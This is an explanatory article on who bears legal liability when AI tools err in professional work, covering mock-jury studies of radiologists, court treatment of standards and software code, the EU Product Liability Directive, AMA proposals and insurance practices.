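A radiologist who overrules a correct AI is in a worse position with jurors, according to an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) describes the experiment. The 1,334 participants were American adults aged 18 to 89 whose main language was English. Each read about one of two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist had missed lung cancer and the patient died.

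Each lawsuit came in five versions, so roughly 130 people read each one. They answered a single question, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?", and a "no" counted as siding with the patient's side. Four of the versions produced these shares against the radiologist:

| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
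| AI also found nothing, and participants learned its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI had flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little or no protection, since the difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. When the AI had found the problem, the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher in the brain case and 13 points higher in the cancer case than when no AI was used. Yet the radiologist had looked at the same scan and made the same mistake in every version.

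### What an error rate does to the judgment

In the third version, participants learned that the AI's false omission rate, the share of the scans it clears that do show disease, was 1%. In the fifth version, the AI had flagged the abnormality, and participants learned that its false discovery rate, the share of flagged scans on which nothing is wrong, was 50%. Here too, fewer people sided against the radiologist than when they knew only that the AI had flagged the abnormality.

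One tool can easily have both error rates. Suppose it reads 1,000 scans, flags 100, and clears the other 900. Of the flagged scans, 50 show no bleed, so its false discovery rate is 50%. Of the cleared scans, 9 show a bleed, so its false omission rate is 1%. The tool still finds 50 of the 59 bleeds, which many hospitals would be glad of.

According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein thinks people tend to regard AI as magic and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they hear that it makes mistakes. This fits the 50% figure well but the 1% figure less well, because an error rate of 1% makes the AI sound excellent. Participants may have reasoned that if the AI is right 99% of the time when it finds nothing, a radiologist who also finds nothing has good grounds for stopping there. If so, a low false discovery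 rate would hurt a radiologist who had ignored a flag, because nearly every flag would be genuine. The experiment did not test this.

The effect was clearer in the brain case, where the 1% figure reduced the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by 16 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 7-point reduction in the cancer case could be due to chance.

Even so, an error rate, which outsiders can measure, changed how people judged the radiologist's care, though they learned nothing about how the AI worked. But the rate has to fit the hospital where the radiologist works. If bleeds were half as common at another hospital, the same tool would find about 25 bleeds in 1,000 scans and raise about 52 false alarms, for a false discovery rate of 67%. A radiologist there who quoted the published 50% would understate her own case. She would know the higher rate only if her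 hospital had tested the tool on its own patients, and most independent hospitals that use such tools don't do this for most of the tools they use.

### Looking at the scan twice

The same research group tested a precaution in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read one of two versions of the brain case. In both, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. In one version, she looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she looked at it both before and after the AI's result arrived.

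Nearly 75% thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in her duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice. That 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist who used no AI in the earlier experiment, so looking twice may remove most of the penalty for overruling the AI.

The two versions differ both in how many times the radiologist looked and in whether she formed an opinion before she knew what the AI had found. Participants may have valued the independent opinion, the extra effort or both. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, an experiment about a fictional legal decision, has a similar limitation, because its versions simultaneously changed what the AI did, how much authority people had and when they could intervene.

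Reading the image before seeing the AI's suggestion may also help the patient. In Dratsch's study, radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image, and wrong suggestions often misled them. The mock-jury study could not test this benefit because the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions.

The extra work depends on how often the tool flags a scan. With the made-up tool above, a radiologist who reads 1,000 scans unaided would look again at 100 at most. But she would give up much of the time AI can save by sorting the scans first, as it did in the Swedish screening trial.

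A doctor can also protect herself by following the AI's flag when she disagrees with it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which clinicians order extra scans and examinations mainly to avoid blame. With a false discovery rate of 50%, half of the patients she sends for follow-up because of a flag would have nothing wrong with them. If enough doctors did this, following the flag would become the custom, and a doctor with good reasons to overrule it would be harder to defend.

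### From a vignette to a trial

Participants in these experiments read a short description, called a vignette, and answer alone, without hearing any testimony or cross-examination. Real jurors would hear experts from both sides, and a patient's lawyer could ask which version of the software an error rate came from and whether the test included patients like her client. Participants also have little reason to concentrate, since nobody gains or loses anything by their answer. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished their survey for failing comprehension questions, though including them did not change the results.

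The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of verdicts. More than half of participants sided against the radiologist even when no AI was involved, but doctors win most of the malpractice cases that American juries decide. The differences between versions are more informative, because every version leaves out the same parts of a trial.

Deliberation could make those differences larger. Research on American juries has long found that the side with a majority at the first vote usually wins. If each of twelve jurors independently sides with the patient with probability p, the chance that at least seven do so at the start is

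P = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

For the brain case, P is about 92% if the AI had flagged the bleed (p = 0.729) and 39% if it had also found nothing (p = 0.50). In that second case, P falls to 7% if jurors also learn the AI's false omission rate (p = 0.34). Good expert testimony might shrink the differences again by giving jurors better grounds for a decision than whether the AI was right. Nobody has tested either effect with groups that hear evidence and deliberate.

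The radiology experiments also let participants blame only the radiologist. A real patient might sue the hospital or the AI's maker as well, although Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently hold physicians more liable than either.

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but lawyers base their offers partly on what they think a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes affect those cases too. In England, a judge decides medical negligence claims without a jury, after hearing medical experts. The German physicians are probably a better guide there than the American public, and they too judged a doctor more harshly for having gone against the AI.

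## Court decisions, professional policy and insurance

Jurors in an AI case may hear that the defendant followed or ignored a published technical standard. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examines how American courts have treated such evidence in cases about older technologies, including ladders, forklifts and medical devices.

### Whether following a standard protects a defendant

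Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" close to "liability". They read the results by hand and kept 107 decisions that discussed standards in a relevant way. The sample includes only reported decisions and mixes states with different laws. It can show what courts have let people use standards for, but not how often those people succeed.

The article is an example of professional AI use. Its authors gave ChatGPT their case summaries and an outline, and had it look for further patterns and draft the parts on the cases and on AI. They then revised the draft. They disclosed all this, and at one point told the model to find a false citation in its own work. One footnote still cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which appears to merge two cases that the article names correctly elsewhere. The main findings agree with long-established law,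 but a lawyer should look up each case before relying on it.

The parties in these cases used standards to argue about seven different things.

| Subject of the argument | Example | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a duty existed | *Syngenta* (2017) | Refused to find a duty in a company's alleged promise to follow an industry policy |
| Whether the defendant was careless or the product defective | *Bhoodai* (2022) | Admitted international standards, but would not tell jurors that breaking one was automatically a breach of duty |
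| Whether a safer design was possible | *Sappington* (2008) | Let the injured side use a standard published after the product was made |
| What people knew at the time | *Fillingane* (2002) | Held that a 1975 standard could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974 |
| Whether the user was to blame | *Whyte* (2003) | Excluded a standard on hammers because jurors might think it bound the user |
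| Whether the seller misled buyers | *Herrera* (2023) | Let experts say that the seller had advertised compliance without testing for it |
| Whether to punish the defendant | *Hernandez* (2015) | Rejected punitive damages because the forklift met the standards |

Complying with a standard almost never settled a case, and violating one was rarely enough to establish liability. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, for example, a recent lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, the judge let Tesla cite an industry classification under which the driver had to supervise the car at all times. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

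Legislators can give more legal weight to compliance with regulations. A Michigan law protected makers of FDA-approved drugs from almost all product liability claims until the state repealed it in 2023. Federal law also blocks many state claims over medical devices that have been through the FDA's full approval process. Most AI devices have not been through it, so their makers get much less protection.

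Many of the 107 cases concern manufacturers, but courts judge doctors and lawyers largely by professional custom. Guidance from a professional body may therefore protect a doctor better than an engineering standard protects a manufacturer. But a court may treat a firm's departure from its own rules as evidence of negligence. For example, a law firm that fails to keep a promise to check every AI summary may end up worse off than one that promises to check only a sample and does so.

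### Standards written before the accidents

Railways had decades of accidents before Congress required safer brakes and couplers in 1893, and car safety standards also followed long experience of crashes. AI frameworks came before such experience. Standards bodies published general frameworks for managing AI risks in 2023, when there had been few court cases and people disagreed about which precautions worked. Hurwitz and Lu consider this order historically unusual, though they call this an intuition they have not tested.

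They expect courts to be slow to treat such standards as a definition of careful conduct. Expert witnesses will probably cite them to show that a precaution was feasible or that a company had a sensible process. This seems right because the frameworks mostly concern process. For example, a company whose management of AI is certified against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 could have good procedures for identifying risks and recording incidents and still not know how often its tool leaves a clause out of a summary. Harvard's anaesthetists could write more specific rules because they had read the files on their own accidents.

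Courts can also unintentionally speed up a change in practice. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated X-rays in 1895, and by 1897 American judges were admitting them as evidence. Advisers soon told surgeons to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves. Stored AI results may have a similar effect, since mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly when an AI had flagged what she missed.

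Courts develop standards of care more slowly when cases settle. In May 2025 a federal judge let the main claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used an AI companion. By January 2026 the parties had reportedly settled. Other companies may have changed their products in response, but no appeals court has used the case to explain what care the developer should have taken.

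### What happened in cases about ordinary software

Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University reviewed more than 800 American injury cases involving software for a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. About 50 of the cases concerned physical injuries. Hardly any involved modern AI, so they looked at how courts had treated conventional software and asked what would carry over to AI.

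Some patients sued over faulty software that hospitals used to manage care, such as programs for handling prescriptions. Others sued physicians who had consulted software when deciding on treatment, or blamed devices containing software, such as surgical robots. Claims against developers were often difficult because the patient had to identify a particular flaw and show that a safer design was available. This is hard even with an ordinary program, and an AI model may have no faulty line of code to find. Claims against physicians depended, as usual, on what a competent colleague would have done.

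Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals judge a tool's legal risk by how likely it is to be wrong, how likely someone is to notice the error in time, how badly a patient could be hurt, and how likely that patient would be to win compensation. A hospital can estimate the first two from local tests and monitoring, without access to the model. Mello and Guha's sample, like Hurwitz and Lu's, leaves out most disputes, because they settle without a published decision.

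### When courts opened the software

Courts have sometimes ordered access to a tool's internals, especially in criminal cases. In *State v. Chun* (2008), people accused of drunk driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breathalyser the police used. The state's supreme court had two firms review the source code, one for the defendants and one for the manufacturer, Draeger. The defendants' firm reported thousands of potential errors, but the court found that almost none of them affected the readings.

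One programming fault did matter, because it could make the final result wrong when a driver had to give a third breath sample. The court ordered a correction and provided a way to recalculate the affected results. It accepted the device as generally reliable, subject to this and other changes. Testers could have found the fault without seeing the code, but only if they had tried the right combination of three samples.

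The court also reduced the amount of breath the device required from women over 60, because many of them could not blow the standard 1.5 litres. The evidence came from measurements of people's breathing. A reviewer who read only the code would have seen the 1.5-litre requirement and had no reason to object to it.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a murder defendant's experts could examine the code of TrueAllele under an order protecting its confidentiality. Prosecutors were relying on the program, which estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Its maker, Cybergenetics, had argued that published validation studies were enough and that the code was a trade secret.

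The judges had reason to doubt that validation studies would reveal everything. A few years earlier, a defence expert had examined the code of another DNA program, developed by New York City's medical examiner, and found an undisclosed function that discarded some of the data. The medical examiner's laboratory stood by its results, but until then defendants could not challenge the function because they did not know it existed.

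A criminal defendant has a stronger claim to see the code than a professional choosing a tool does. The defendant did not choose the software, may go to prison because of a single result, and has a constitutional right to challenge the evidence against him. He can't check that result against the right answer, because nobody knows for certain whose DNA is in the crime-scene sample. A solicitor can test a tool repeatedly on old contracts whose contents she knows, and buy a different product if she is not satisfied.

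She would also learn less from reviewing a language model's code than from reviewing a breathalyser's. A person can read the instruction that handles a breathalyser's third sample, but a language model's behaviour comes from its weights rather than from readable instructions.

### Missing records

Judges can also deal with opacity by holding missing evidence against whoever should have kept it. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. Nobody could then value the stones, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality that would fit the setting, unless the goldsmith produced them and proved otherwise.

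The Court of Appeal applied the idea to missing measurements in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010). A seaman's family claimed that noise on the company's ships had damaged his hearing. The company had a duty to measure the noise but never did. The court held that an employer whose breach of duty makes evidence unavailable risks adverse findings, and the family won.

A hospital with a duty to monitor an AI tool could face the same argument if it kept no results. A judge might accept fairly thin evidence from a patient that the tool had probably performed badly on people like her, because the hospital had failed to collect anything better. The argument would not apply to a firm that had no duty to record its staff's use of a chatbot, because it would not have destroyed or withheld evidence by keeping no records.

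American federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act if someone failed to take reasonable steps to keep data they should have preserved for a lawsuit. The judge may tell jurors to assume the lost data was unfavourable only if that person meant to deprive the other side of it. A vendor that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, before anyone expects a claim, will probably escape this penalty, so a professional is safer keeping her own records.

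### New European rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further by combining disclosure and the burden of proof in one scheme. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly defines software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless.

An injured person must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The injured person must normally still prove that the product was defective, but the court presumes a defect if:

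- the manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

Another rule applies when the injured person still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its link to the injury, especially because the technology is complicated. She then needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely, and the court presumes it exists unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. For example, a patient could rely on test results showing that a diagnostic tool often missed her condition, without explaining what happened inside the model.

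The directive concerns manufacturers and defective products, so it does not define careful use. Under it, individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged private property and lost personal data, but a company that loses money because an AI tool missed a clause in its lease cannot. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased the burden of proof in cases about fault, including some against users, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

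Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. They can make some choices themselves, such as whether a manufacturer may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't sue a company under the directive alone, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

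### Who wants whom to pay

Contracts can assign responsibility to the user before anyone is hurt. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that followed the use of software to screen for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a term is reasonable if the doctor can examine the patient and reach her own conclusion, but much less so if she has two minutes and no way to check the software's answer.

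*Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (KevinMD, 2026), written by a former independent reviewer of medical cases in Texas, argues that real review requires the records, enough time to compare them, and the authority to disagree. A vendor's disclaimer makes the clinician responsible for a review without providing any of these.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, published a framework on liability for clinical AI in late October 2026. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which make one side pay the other's losses. The AMA reasons that physicians cannot be expected to prevent every harm when much of an AI tool's development and deployment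 is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

Two weeks later the AMA called for legislation. Bettelheim reports that it wants:

- physicians to be protected from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended;
- hospitals, insurers or vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require a physician to use a particular product;
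- AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

Disclosure would help even if legislators rejected the rest, because a doctor can only choose a tool carefully if she knows how well it works and for whom. The AMA has also said, in a policy on AI tools that support clinical decisions, that it will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evaluating the tools and showing the evidence behind their advice.

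*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, the head of the Coalition for Health AI, who describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and who will be responsible for them. Anderson says that health care providers are liable in most states when something goes wrong, and that hospitals worry about agents leaving their protected systems and exposing patients' records.

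Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI tools perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each group has an obvious interest in its own position, but it is possible to judge more objectively who can prevent a given error. A developer can test a new version before releasing it, a hospital can compare the tool's results with its own patients' diagnoses, and a doctor may be the only one who knows that a laboratory result is missing. A rule that made any one of them pay for every error would give the others too little reason to prevent the errors they can.

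### Would a shield make users careless?

The usual objection to protecting physicians is that people take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes. Suppose a tool makes a harmful error in 1% of cases, each error costs $5,000 on average, and a check that costs $20 catches 80% of the errors. The check prevents an average loss of

0.01 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $40

per case, so it is worth doing. A physician who would have to pay for the errors has a financial reason to check, but a shielded physician saves $20 by skipping it. The argument is weaker when the user can't detect the error. If the check caught only 20% of the errors, it would prevent a loss of $10 and would not be worth $20 to anyone. Liability could then still influence whether a hospital buys the tool, but not how a doctor uses it on a given patient.

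Evidence from ordinary malpractice law is mixed on whether liability makes doctors more careful. A 2019 study by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in the American military's health system, where active-duty service members could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals but their families could. Doctors spent about 5% less on hospital care when the patient could not sue, with no measurable harm to patients. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black reported in 2022 that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states capped malpractice damages. Neither study involved AI, and reluctance to order needless scans is different from reluctance to check a computer's advice. Still, the second study is a good reason not to assume that professional pride will be enough to keep doctors careful.

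The AMA's proposal partly meets the objection because it protects only physicians who use a product "as intended". If the instructions require a physician to compare the tool's advice with the patient's records, one who doesn't would presumably lose her protection. But vendors write the instructions, and they could require checks so thorough that no busy physician would do them, which would bring back the problem with the Alabama licence. It would be better for a professional body or regulator to define a few feasible checks and make the protection depend on them.

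### What insurers exclude and what they ask for

Some insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI errors, which professionals usually expect their insurance to cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional generative AI exclusions for general business policies that took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that include professional liability. It excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI, so a consultant whose policy contained it could be uninsured for a mistake in an AI-drafted report, even if she had checked the draft carefully.

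Such an exclusion gives a firm a reason to avoid AI or hide its use, but no reason to use it well. Insurers can encourage better practice through conditions of cover. An insurer could require a law firm to look up every citation before filing, or a clinic to keep an inventory of its AI tools. The condition has to be specific, because after a loss the insurer and the firm are likely to dispute what a promise of "appropriate human oversight" required. Professional regulators may also restrict what insurers can exclude. English solicitors, for example, must have cover that meets their regulator's minimum terms, which limit the permitted exclusions.

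Some insurers cover AI failures directly. Munich Re has offered guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for instance, the policy might cover the resulting losses. Insurers can write such a policy with only black-box access, but they need a repeatable test that represents the customer's work. Tanner reports that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance for its service.

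Certification may eventually help insurers tell careful customers from careless ones. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, combines AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, with audits and insurance. A certificate based on repeated technical tests is more informative than one that covers only a company's procedures. The organisation that sets the standard also has a commercial interest in certifying customers, although an insurer that certifies too leniently will pay more claims. Hurwitz and Lu wrote in 2026 that AI had no mature system of insurers or certifiers, and these early products do not yet provide one.

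### Whether anyone can put a price on care

Anaesthetists' falling premiums were some of the best evidence that their monitoring rules worked. No insurer has published comparable data for AI, such as how many claims involved a tool, how the professional checked it, and how much the insurer paid. Insurers may have useful unpublished data, but many claims take years to arrive, and a claim file may not mention that someone used AI.

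Even with good records, insurers would need time to learn which precautions deserve a discount. Suppose 1% of firms that don't check their AI output have a claim each year, and checking reduces this to 0.7%. An insurer would need to follow about 11,600 firms in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It would also have to allow for other differences between the groups, since firms that check AI output are probably careful in other ways.

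Insurers face a separate problem when many customers use the same model. If an insurer covers 10,000 firms and each has an independent 1% chance of a claim in a year, it can expect roughly 80 to 120 claims in most years. If the only risk is instead a 1% chance each year of a fault in one model that all the firms use, the average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer will have none in most years and 10,000 in about one year in 100. It could therefore learn very little from a long run of profitable years about how careful its customers were or whether the premium was high enough.

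Exclusions make the shortage of data worse, because an insurer that won't pay for AI losses has little reason to investigate them. Insurers that do cover such losses could start by asking on their claim forms which tool and version the professional used, what she asked it to do, what she checked, and whether the check could have caught the error.
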